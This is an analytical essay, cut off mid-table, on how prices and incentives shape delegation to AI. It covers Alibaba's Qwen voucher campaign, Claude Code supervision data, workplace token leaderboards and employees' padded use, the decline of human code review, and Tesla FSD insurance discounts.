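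Outcome-based pricing is spreading beyond customer service, mostly through private contracts. OpenAI has begun to let some large customers pay only after its AI completes a task, and the coding company Cognition promises up to $10 million in credits if its work is worth less than the customer paid. 董's *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”* takes both examples from an August 2026 report in The Information and warns of disputes over whether software or marketing earned a result. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* also expects "haggling over definitions". Small buyers have to accept the seller's definitions, which large buyers can negotiate.

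### Free tea through Qwen

In February 2026, Alibaba paid consumers to order through an AI agent, Qwen, in a 3-billion-yuan Lunar New Year campaign that drew more than 120 million orders in six days. In the first phase, people who updated the app or invited a new user got a 25-yuan voucher for a free milk tea, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). Users placed five million orders in five hours and ten million in nine. The rush overwhelmed the app, and KrASIA reports that Alibaba paused parts of the promotion.

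The decision rule explains why so many people took the offer, and why their orders are weak evidence of trust in the agent. Suppose a tea is worth 25 yuan to someone and the wrong tea is worth nothing, so her stake is 25 yuan. A 25-yuan voucher then lowers the accuracy she requires by 100 percentage points. Since the worst outcome is a free drink she doesn't like, she would order through Qwen however inaccurate it was.

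The same voucher applied to a 2,500-yuan flight would lower her requirement by only one percentage point, assuming a ticket for the wrong day were worthless. A fixed voucher therefore steers people towards cheap purchases, where mistakes matter least. A percentage discount wouldn't have this advantage, because it grows with the price of the purchase. Alibaba's design was sound in this one respect. But success with milk tea is weak evidence that Qwen can choose flights or insurance, and a customer who gets used to accepting its suggestions for drinks may accept them just as readily when more is at stake.

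People also delegated less than the order count suggests. In Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026), a customer asks an agent for milk tea, picks one of its suggestions from nearby shops and specifies how she likes it. The agent handles the order, but the customer makes the main choice and can catch a mistake before she pays.

#### Whether the habit lasted

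Daily use of Qwen fell after the holiday. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver, told the US broadcaster NPR that he ordered one free tea through Qwen, then went back to Doubao, a rival chatbot from ByteDance, and didn't use Qwen again.

The size of the fall is hard to establish because sources disagree about the peak. NPR cites the research firm QuestMobile's estimate of 73.5 million users on February 7, while KrASIA gives a holiday peak of 30 million, up from fewer than ten million at the start of the month. Neither gives a figure for daily use after the campaign. KrASIA adds that Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao also lost daily users after the holiday. Their owners had run promotions too, so the decline is weak evidence about ordering through an agent in particular.

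Even after dropping from its peak, use could have settled above its earlier level, so some of the habit may have lasted. Wang (2026) reports for Alibaba that about 1.56 million people aged 60 and over made their first online purchase through Qwen during the campaign, and that nearly half of all orders came from counties and rural areas. For people who had never bought anything online, the voucher may have made it worth learning how, which they would need to do only once. That is one of the better reasons to pay for delegation, but they might have learned just as much by using the same voucher in an ordinary shopping app.

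Alibaba could have measured habit by giving vouchers to a random group and comparing their unsubsidised orders with other people's a few months later. It could have measured suitability by tracking refunds, complaints and wrong orders. The public figures include neither measure. So far, the campaign is strong evidence that people will place a cheap order through an agent when given 25 yuan to do so, but almost no evidence on whether the task suited an agent or whether people would use one again without the voucher.

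Convenience alone may not be enough to get people to buy through a chatbot. KrASIA cites a Walmart executive who told Wired that shoppers were three times less likely to buy products sold inside ChatGPT than products that linked to Walmart's own site. The products may have differed, so the gap needn't reflect how people feel about buying through a chatbot.

### How experienced users supervise coding agents

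A voucher pays for someone's first try of an agent, but data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, give a better idea of what people do after hundreds of tries. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. At that time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

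Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, stopping it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next.) Anthropic interprets the difference as a change in how people supervise the agent: beginners approve each step, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

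That is plausible, but interruptions per turn can exaggerate how closely people watch. An agent that runs without approval may do more in each turn, which leaves more to interrupt. If, for example, a less experienced user interrupted 5% of turns with five actions each, that would be one interruption per 100 actions. A more experienced user who interrupted 9% of turns with 12 actions each would step in less often, at 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions.

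The comparison also covers different people. Those who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to continue, and some may have preferred less supervision from the start. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests more delegation can be justified as a system improves, although it doesn't separate the effect of better models from that of better users.

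Anthropic also looked at software that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical in a long task, and companies may review the finished product in ways that Anthropic can't see. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible.

#### Expertise and the choice of task

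Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some evidence on task suitability from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from users with expertise in the task, compared with five for novices.

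The experts' sessions also went better. When similar kinds of work with similar value were compared, novices reached a success that the records could verify, for example through passing tests, in 15% of sessions, while people with at least intermediate expertise did so in 28% to 33%. In this setting, then, people delegate more per instruction where delegation works better, without being rewarded for it.

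The link between expertise and success may be partly an artefact of the method. Claude rated both from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly for other reasons could therefore make its user look like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't observe whether anyone later used the code.

#### Whether price played a part

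Neither study compares users who faced different prices, so neither measures how paying for an agent affects its use. Subscribers within their quota may have given the agent more freedom because the next task was free, or because they had come to trust it. A change in prices could help separate these explanations. According to Gupta, Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025 that affected fewer than 5% of subscribers, and let those on the Max plan buy extra use at metered rates. A study could test whether the heaviest users stopped delegating small jobs, or checked their work more closely, once the next task had a price.

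In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check, instead of the user's approval of each action, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans. A week earlier, it had stopped charging subscribers for the small amount of computing that the check uses, which made it slightly cheaper to let the agent run. The effect of this more recent price change would be harder to interpret, because a rise in use of the automatic check could come from the new default instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of requests for permission, and that 25% of interactive sessions already started with the requests turned off. Many of those approvals were probably routine, but at that rate asking for permission may add little real checking.

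## Do workplace usage targets produce useful delegation?

At work, the employer usually pays for the AI, so an employee can delegate another task at no cost to herself. Some employers also reward her for delegating, which they measure by the tokens she uses, what those tokens cost, or the number of weeks in which she uses a tool. High usage can earn her praise, a place on a leaderboard, or perhaps a better performance review.

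Evidence from one company suggests that a demanding target brings in new users but also produces a lot of pointless use. It is much less clear whether targets lead staff to hand over work that AI does badly or to review its output less carefully.

### How employers came to count AI use

Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the first token leaderboard he knows of appeared at the e-commerce company Shopify in 2025. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that same year Shopify told staff that using AI effectively was "a fundamental expectation", and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. Microsoft has had a dashboard of its heaviest token users since January 2026.

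An engineer at Salesforce described a stricter system to Gergely. A widget showed engineers the minimum they should spend each month, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. A web page let them look up any colleague's spending. Salesforce also ranks teams by how many AI courses they complete and how much they use its tools, according to 404 Media's *Salesforce's internal AI leaderboard has teams competing for little trophies*.

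Companies track AI use partly to overcome habit. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026), argued that most people won't try something new without an incentive. Some executives also believe that heavy use pays for itself. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive".

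Tokens are also easy to count, while the results that matter can take a long time to appear and have many causes. Amazon sometimes measures use instead for this reason, according to Terkowitz's *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026).

Some of the loudest advocates of heavy AI use have other reasons to want it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that process those tokens. One engineer at Meta suspected that Meta wanted more recorded AI sessions to train its next coding model, but had no direct evidence.

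### Meta's leaderboard

In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that Meta employees were competing on a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's Claude models. According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), an employee had built it independently. The leaderboard tracked more than 85,000 staff, listed the 250 who used the most tokens and gave them titles such as "Token Legend".

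Meta staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each, and the top user used 281 billion. At $5 per million tokens, the total would cost about $300 million. Gergely estimates $900 million at Anthropic's public prices but expects Meta gets a large discount.

Claudeonomics had no official link to pay. Meta had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and in January it changed its review system to offer top performers bonuses of 200% or more. But impact is different from token use, and the reporting doesn't show that a place on the leaderboard improved anyone's rating. Meta has a separate, official token dashboard for software engineers.

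In a lawsuit reported in Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), 26 employees claim that Meta considered token use and AI activity when it chose whom to lay off in May. They also say that Meta kept counting while people were on sick or maternity leave, which lowered their scores.

Claudeonomics went offline two days after the story broke. A message on the page said it had closed because its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta said the employee had closed it without being asked. But Gergely writes that Meta shut it down after a public backlash, and suggests that the company may have noticed the waste.

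### Amazon's leaderboard

Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, scored staff on their activity in Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

In May 2026, some Amazon employees said that colleagues were "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, by having MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents, automate unnecessary work (Ars Technica, *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools*, 2026). That account is second-hand, but some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb Amazon's internal AI leaderboard themselves (*Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*). One did so after management complained that they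 weren't using AI enough.

Roytburg reports that Amazon had told employees that token use did not count in performance reviews, but several suspected that managers looked at the figures anyway.

Amazon switched off KiroRank in late May. It said it did so because the leaderboard had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI, but several employees thought the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026), a spokesperson described KiroRank as an informal tracker built by a group of employees and said Amazon tracks tokens to measure costs.

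If employees believe that low token use could cost them a bonus, the leaderboard works like a payment for delegation, even if they are wrong about the official policy. For an employee who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of losing a $10,000 bonus this way, ignoring the count carries an expected loss of $1,000.

### Padded use

Most of the reporting describes employees using simple methods to inflate their AI use. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely that they asked an AI questions the company's documentation already answered, even though this was ten times slower than reading it. The engineer also had AI build prototypes of features and then threw them away. Salesforce engineers asked AI to build whole products unrelated to their jobs.

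Using AI only to meet a usage target wastes money and time, but it isn't over-delegation, because nobody relies on the output. It also makes the usage count useless for judging how much real work staff have handed over.

How a target is designed affects how much padding it produces. At Salesforce, many engineers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone aimed 5% above last month's average, spending would rise by 63% in ten months, even if no one delegated more real work.

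#### A company that halved its target

Anecdotes can't show how common padding is or what happens when an employer reduces the pressure. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the text and time of every query that staff at a Chinese medical-device company sent to the company's internal AI assistant. The assistant searched technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Only 14.8% of employees tried the assistant in its first month.

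The company then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees got a warning the first time they missed the target and a fine of 200 yuan (about $29, or 2% of average monthly pay) for repeated misses. For someone who would otherwise have submitted nothing, avoiding the fine was worth one yuan a query, so it made sense to submit the queries that took the least effort.

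By the end of June, three months after the requirement began, 59.1% of employees had used the assistant at least once, while the rest had never used it despite the threat of a fine. There was no comparison group at this stage, so some users might have tried it without the requirement.

In July 2025, headquarters lowered the target to 100 after complaints about the time it took. It announced the change in a memo that some branches treated as binding and others as guidance, so branches switched at different times and some never did.

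| Behaviour of employees who used the assistant | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped exactly at the target | 12% | 11% |
| Went more than 10% over it | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Gong and colleagues compared branches that had switched to the lower target with branches that had not. They estimate that the switch cut use by 29 queries per employee a month, or 30%. About 26 of those 29 queries were repeated or off-task. Useful queries fell by about three, which could easily be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a loss of up to 12.

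Sales staff sold 7% more under the lower target. This effect is surprisingly large, since 29 queries at two minutes each take about an hour a month, well under 1% of working time. Gong and colleagues suggest that staff may also have used the assistant for more relevant tasks, or stopped rushing through queries at the end of the month when they should have been selling. The sales data come from only eight branches, and the margin of error runs from roughly 1% to 14%, so the true gain may be much smaller.

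Unlike most evidence on delegation at work, this study isolates the effect of an incentive. But it compares a lower target with a higher one and doesn't test what happens without a target. It also doesn't measure whether the assistant's answers were right or whether anyone checked them. The company may have needed some pressure to get people started, but 200 queries a month was too much.

### Work that AI does badly

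The evidence that usage targets cause over-delegation is weaker. The Microsoft engineer admitted to always using an agent, even for work that was much faster by hand, and then watching it fail. Suppose a fix takes 20 minutes by hand and 35 with an agent that keeps making mistakes. If the engineer's time costs $60 an hour, the company loses $15 plus the price of the tokens, while its dashboard shows AI adoption rising.

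An Amazon developer described a similar problem in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026). Her employer expected her to use Kiro, which often wrote faulty code that she had to repair or discard. She called this "trying to AI my way out of a problem that AI caused". She and the Microsoft engineer caught many of the errors, so their employers mainly lost time. Two accounts can't show how often this happens or how many errors reach customers.

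There is better evidence that AI suits some work more than other work. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers who began using AI completed 44% more changes in code projects started since 2022. In older projects the gain was 12%, which could have been due to chance. A company-wide token target puts the same pressure on a developer who maintains a 2012 program as on a developer who is starting a new one.

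### A company that doubled its output

The same company provides the most detailed evidence on review. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output as the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before they merge it into the main code.

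He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, reaching the goal after ten months. Pull requests also got larger, so developers didn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. The median size grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

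Human review did not keep up as the company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The table shows what became of every 100 pull requests, calculated by applying the change in volume to the shares that He and colleagues report.

| Review received | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
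| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People did more reviewing in total, but about nine times as many changes received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

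The extra volume of code meant that all code got less human review, not just the code written by AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as the others and received slightly more comments. Some of the lost review may be harmless because automated reviewers also catch errors, but the study doesn't measure how well they do it.

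*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI use. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show traces of AI use. But the gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it.

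#### What the revert rate misses

When a merged change causes trouble, developers can revert it to restore the earlier code. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that quality held up.

The number of bad changes, which is what matters to the customers they harm, can grow even if their share of all changes stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, AI raised each developer's pull requests to 1.8 times their earlier level and reverts to 1.4 times.

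Developers also often repair a faulty change with a new one instead of reverting it. Pull requests that fix bugs rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests overall. These fixes might address old faults that nobody previously had time for or new ones that AI introduced, and the data don't distinguish between the two.

To look for new faults, He and colleagues checked what developers did in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. The developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to add a feature. But this test misses faults that appear later or that a colleague fixes, and faults may take longer to find if fewer people read the code. Reverts and quick fixes also don't capture security holes or code that becomes harder to maintain.

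The only evidence of serious failures linked to usage pressure is anecdotal. A Meta developer told Gergely that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some outages, and that the person responsible for one of the outages seemed more interested in producing a lot of code than in producing good code.

### More code than finished software

Merged pull requests are a better measure of useful work than tokens, but they can still overstate a company's gains. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows its estimates for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

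| Measure | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for human work at the next stage.

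A simplified version of their model shows how strict this limit is. Suppose code and human work both start at 1 and matter equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is:

**(½ · code⁻³ + ½ · human work⁻³)^(−1/3)**

If code rises to 2.8 and human work stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. An employer in this position would gain more by speeding up review than by rewarding staff for generating more code. Demirer similarly suggested to MIT Sloan that companies find the stages that take up too much of people's time and use AI to ease them.

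The number of releases may understate the benefit, because a team that publishes a new version every month can put more into each one. But data from four app marketplaces also suggest a modest gain. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether users need more time to discover them. Their data also leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

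### Why these results don't show the effect of usage targets

The company that doubled its output set a target for merged pull requests, which engineers could meet without using AI. Everyone received the target on the same day, so He and colleagues had no group without it for comparison and instead estimated the effect of adopting AI. Output changed little when the company announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as their use accumulated.

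The developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use more AI because they have more work to do. Paying a light user to double her token count would therefore not necessarily move her towards the heavy users' results.

Demirer and colleagues likewise measure what happens after developers adopt tools, for whatever reason. Their data don't record who had a usage target, and people who adopt a tool because they want it may use it more sensibly than people trying to meet a quota. Both studies show what an employer might gain from AI and where bottlenecks limit that gain, but neither shows how much of it a usage target would produce.

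Token counts were also a poor measure of results. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Each additional pull request cost roughly $45 in tokens, which may still be good value. But a manager who judged productivity by token counts would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

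### What employers measure now

Since closing KiroRank, Amazon has adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which reports describe differently. Heise says it measures how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code, which would still reward AI use. The Miami Herald says it measures code that ships rather than tokens consumed, which is closer to a measure of results. According to People Matters, Amazon's retail division tracks adoption and frequency of use as well as output.

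Amazon has not given up on usage metrics either. In the October 2026 memo that Terkowitz published, its senior engineers call token use, adoption and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" and prefer to judge staff by long-term outcomes. But they also report that these numbers "correlate well with the outputs that matter". Osmonbekov's (2026) headline, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, stressed the warning, while Tilo's (2026), *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, stressed the decision to keep using the metrics.

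The correlation between token use and output, even if real, is a weak argument for a usage target. When nobody rewards token use, people who use many tokens are often those who get a lot done. Once employers reward it, people who get little done may use many tokens too, which weakens the correlation.

| What the employer counts | How staff can raise it without useful work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
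| Tokens or spending | Run agents on needless tasks | Whether anyone used the output |
| Weekly use of a tool | Submit one trivial query a week | Almost everything about the work |
| Merged pull requests | Split changes, or agree to approve each other's | Review quality, later faults |
| Deployed code | Ship small or unnecessary changes | Whether customers benefit |
| Long-term outcomes | Harder, but staff can claim credit for others' work | Little, though results arrive late |

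A weekly-use target such as Amazon's can prompt people to try a tool without giving them a reason to run many pointless queries, because a single query satisfies it. But meeting the target shows very little about whether the tool helped.

Employees don't necessarily cheat when their employer counts finished work. At the company with the doubling target, the researchers found no sign that developers were splitting changes to meet it. Pull requests grew larger, and features and bug fixes grew faster than maintenance work. But the study doesn't report whether individual pay depended on the count, and a personal bonus might have led more people to game it. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* that Scott Wu, who runs the coding company Cognition, also wants employers to measure output.

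Even an honest count of merged changes doesn't reward careful review, a problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts. A paper by He and colleagues recommends that employers also set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and decide in advance which changes can go without a human reviewer. Coverage alone would be easy to fake, since an approval without comment takes seconds. Employers could better assess depth by having a second person examine a random sample of approved changes and count the faults the first reviewer missed.

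Shopify checks its usage numbers by talking to the heaviest users. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, asks them what they are building, which would make padded use embarrassing to explain. He told Gergely that the company had renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. If someone's daily spending spikes, an automatic cut-off stops the agent until that person confirms that the spending was deliberate. Shopify still shows each employee's token spending on an internal profile, so some pressure to use AI probably remains.

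## Do drivers keep watching the road when automated miles are cheaper?

An employer who rewards AI use can rarely tell whether staff check the output. Car makers can more easily tell whether drivers are supervising the system, because cars with partial driving automation already have sensors that detect hands on the wheel or eyes on the road. An insurer with those data could reward drivers for supervising the system as well as for using it. The two US schemes for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), one from Lemonade and one from Tesla's own insurance business, reward use but do very little to reward supervision.

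Many drivers watch the road less closely when they use partial automation, and some pay even less attention as they get used to it. But nobody offered the drivers in these studies cheaper insurance, so the results don't show whether a discount would change how closely they watch.

### What an automated mile is worth

Lemonade charges one Arizona driver a base premium of $98.64, plus about 10 cents for each ordinary mile and 5 cents for each FSD mile, according to Grieve's *This Auto Insurer Is Offering a ‘50% Discount’*. The discount doesn't change the base premium. The table assumes the base premium is monthly and the driver covers 1,000 miles a month.

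| Share of miles with FSD | Monthly bill | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $198.64 | – |
| Half | $173.64 | 13% |
| All | $148.64 | 25% |

Lemonade's chief business officer, Maya Prosor, told Grieve that some FSD users save 30% to 40%. At this driver's rates, someone would have to drive almost 1,500 miles a month, all on FSD, to save 30% from the discount alone. The customers she described may pay lower base premiums or be comparing Lemonade with their previous insurer.

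The discount is also too small to persuade many people to buy FSD, which costs $99 a month. Saving 5 cents a mile, a driver would need 1,980 automated miles a month to recover that, so the discount mainly affects people who already subscribe.

Lemonade's discount is per mile, so it is worth more per hour on fast roads. Five cents a mile comes to $3.25 an hour on a motorway at 65 mph and $1 an hour in town at 20 mph. This is useful because partial automation works best on motorways, but people who like FSD probably already use it there. If so, a disproportionate share of the miles the discount adds will be in town.

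Tesla rewards FSD use in one of two ways, depending on the customer's state. The first, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance*, is a discount of up to 10% on certain parts of the policy. Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount* reports that customers get the full discount once they use FSD for half their miles, so automating more miles earns them nothing further. The Lemonade customer in the table, also using FSD for half their miles, saves 13%, so the two offers are closer than their headline discounts of 50% and 10%.

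### Tesla's score pays the worst drivers most

Tesla's other reward works through its Safety Score, a number from 0 to 100 that helps set the monthly premium. In April 2026 Tesla launched a version that gives every FSD mile a perfect 100. It applied at first to new policies in six states, including Arizona and Texas, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Update* (2026). Tesla averages those miles with the driver's score for the miles she drives herself:

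**Adjusted score = share of FSD miles × 100 + share of manual miles × her own score**

A driver who scores 70 and uses FSD for 60% of her miles gets 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88.

| Driver's own score | Adjusted score at 60% FSD | Adjusted score at 90% FSD | Gain from one more percentage point of FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 88 | 97 | 0.30 |
| 80 | 92 | 98 | 0.20 |
| 95 | 98 | 99.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

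A driver who scores 70 gains six times as much from each extra point of automation as one who scores 95. Tesla's explanation of the formula doesn't convert points into dollars, so the size of the reward is unclear.

There is a good argument for this pattern. Tesla calculates the score from a prediction of how many collisions a driver will have per million miles. Reversing the formula in Tesla's *Safety Score* gives about 0.85 collisions for a score of 70, 0.41 for 95 and 0.33 for 100. If FSD miles really deserve a score of 100, a mile handed over by the driver who scores 70 prevents six times as much expected harm as a mile handed over by the driver who scores 95. By the earlier rule that a discount should match the harm prevented, the worse driver's reward per mile should also be six times as large.

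The argument depends on FSD being equally safe whoever supervises it. But a driver who loses points for tailgating, speeding and braking hard may also supervise it carelessly. Suppose FSD had 0.6 predicted collisions per million miles under her supervision. Those miles should score 84, and she should gain 0.14 points for each extra percentage point of automation, rather than the 0.30 that Tesla's formula gives her.

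Automating more miles also gives her less reason to improve her own driving. If she drives every mile herself, raising her own score by one point raises her final score by one point. At 60% automation, the same improvement adds 0.4 points to her final score, and at 90% it adds 0.1.

### What inattention does to the score

Looking away from the road while FSD is on usually doesn't affect the score. The one exception in the formula is what Tesla calls a forced disengagement. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* explains that the system switches off for the rest of the trip after three warnings that the driver has become inattentive or hasn't moved the wheel enough. A driver who responds to a warning in time and then looks away again loses no points.

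A lockout of this kind multiplies the predicted collision rate for that day by 1.18, which lowers an otherwise perfect daily score from 100 to 96.6. The previous version of the formula multiplied the rate by 1.32, which gave a score of 92.8. Tesla says it fitted the new formula to more than 26.5 billion miles of driving, so the smaller penalty may reflect better evidence. But the formula predicts collisions in miles driven without FSD. It uses a lockout as evidence of how someone drives by hand, and the automated miles keep their perfect score.

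Averaging over the month shrinks the penalty further. Suppose the driver who scores 70 and automates 60% of her miles spreads her driving evenly over 30 days and has one lockout. Her own score for that day falls by almost nine points, but her adjusted score for the month falls by only 0.12. She can make up the loss by using FSD for about four more of every thousand miles she drives.

The older formula counted late-night miles against a driver even when FSD was on. The new one measures risk factors only over miles driven without FSD, so using FSD for a 2 a.m. trip apparently removes that penalty. Without FSD, an otherwise perfect driver loses about six points if late-night driving makes up 10% of her time after Tesla's weighting by hour. Tired people may well be safer with FSD than without it, but they are poor supervisors, and the formula scores FSD miles as if they were supervised perfectly.

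One rule in Tesla's Safety Score supports attentive driving. The score doesn't count hard braking or sharp turns in the five seconds after a driver takes over from FSD. Without that exemption, drivers might hesitate to brake when the system makes a mistake.

Lemonade's public description of its discount doesn't mention attention. But a driver who is locked out pays the full rate for the rest of the trip, which costs the Arizona driver 50 cents over ten miles.

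### Pricing the driver and the system together

Shai Wininger, Lemonade's co-founder, told reporters that FSD still needs a skilled driver and that the 50% discount reflects the improvement in "you as a driver using this technology", not the technology by itself (quoted in Electrek). By that reasoning, if people with FSD look at their phones more often but still crash half as often, the price already accounts for their inattention. Lemonade also says that its prices depend on the car's sensors and software version, which lets it charge more for a weaker system.

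This is a sound way to set prices for people who already use FSD, but it becomes less reliable if the discount changes how they supervise. Suppose, using invented figures, that people driving by hand crash once per million miles and FSD with nobody watching would crash 50 times. If drivers prevent 99% of those crashes, the rate is 0.5 per million miles, which justifies charging half price. If they prevent 98%, the rate doubles to one, the same as driving by hand, and the discount should be zero. A lapse too small for most drivers to notice in themselves could therefore eliminate the saving.

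Risk may also not be the only reason for the size of Lemonade's discount. Prosor described it to Grieve as a long-term investment in winning customers. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, called it marketing and compared it to a shop that doubles the list price of cereal and then advertises half off. Fewer crashes also don't guarantee lower claim costs. Robert Hartwig, a former president of the Insurance Information Institute, expects automation to reduce accidents, but cars full of sensors and cameras can cost more to repair after a crash.

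Tesla's insurance discount for using FSD is hard to reconcile with its safety claims. If FSD were ten times as safe as a human driver, someone who used it for half her miles would have 45% fewer crashes, but Tesla takes at most 10% off some parts of her premium. Premiums also cover theft, hail and the cost of running the company, which explains part of the gap. The rest suggests that Tesla's insurance business expects a smaller benefit than Tesla advertises.

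### The disputed crash statistics

Lemonade bases its discount on Tesla's safety data, which it says show that FSD miles are twice as safe as manual ones. Its description of the offer includes no claims figures of its own. When the policy launched, Reuters noted in Carrier Management that it wasn't clear what data the insurer had. The quality of Tesla's statistics therefore matters a lot.

Tesla's leaders have claimed that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) summarises a May 2026 Reuters investigation that found two serious faults in this comparison. For cars using FSD, Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag. For the average US vehicle, it used a crash rate that included much milder accidents. According to Grieve, outside analysts told Reuters that Teslas with FSD travel about three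 times as far between crashes as typical cars.

The second fault is that the average American car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many safety features, such as newer forms of automatic braking. Suppose a new car without FSD goes 1.5 times as far between crashes as a typical car. FSD would then account for only a twofold advantage instead of a threefold one, and twofold is also the figure Lemonade uses. If new cars went twice as far, FSD would account for only a 1.5-fold advantage. An insurer needs to compare a Tesla with FSD on to the same Tesla with it off.

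#### Where people use the system

Even that comparison can mislead if people choose where to switch FSD on. Suppose that, with or without FSD, everyone crashes once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in town. A driver covers 500 miles on each kind of road, using FSD for 400 of the motorway miles and 100 of the town miles.

| | Motorway miles | Town miles | Crashes per million miles |
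|---|---|---|---|
| With FSD | 400 | 100 | 1.6 |
| Without FSD | 100 | 400 | 3.4 |

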